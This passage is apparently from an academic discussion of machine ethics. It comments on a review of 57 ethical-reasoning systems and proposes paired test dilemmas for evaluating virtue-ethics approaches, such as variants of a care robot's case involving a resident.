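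Morgan and Wyner recorded each article's example scenarios and limitations, but their form had no question about test results or faithfulness to an ethical theory. Their review therefore can't be used to determine how many of the 57 systems would pass any of the checks above. They recommend that researchers build realistic dilemmas and data for comparing methods. For virtue ethics, paired cases would be much more informative. One version of the resident's case could include yesterday's promise and the other leave it out, or the two could differ only in why the robot tells the nurse.
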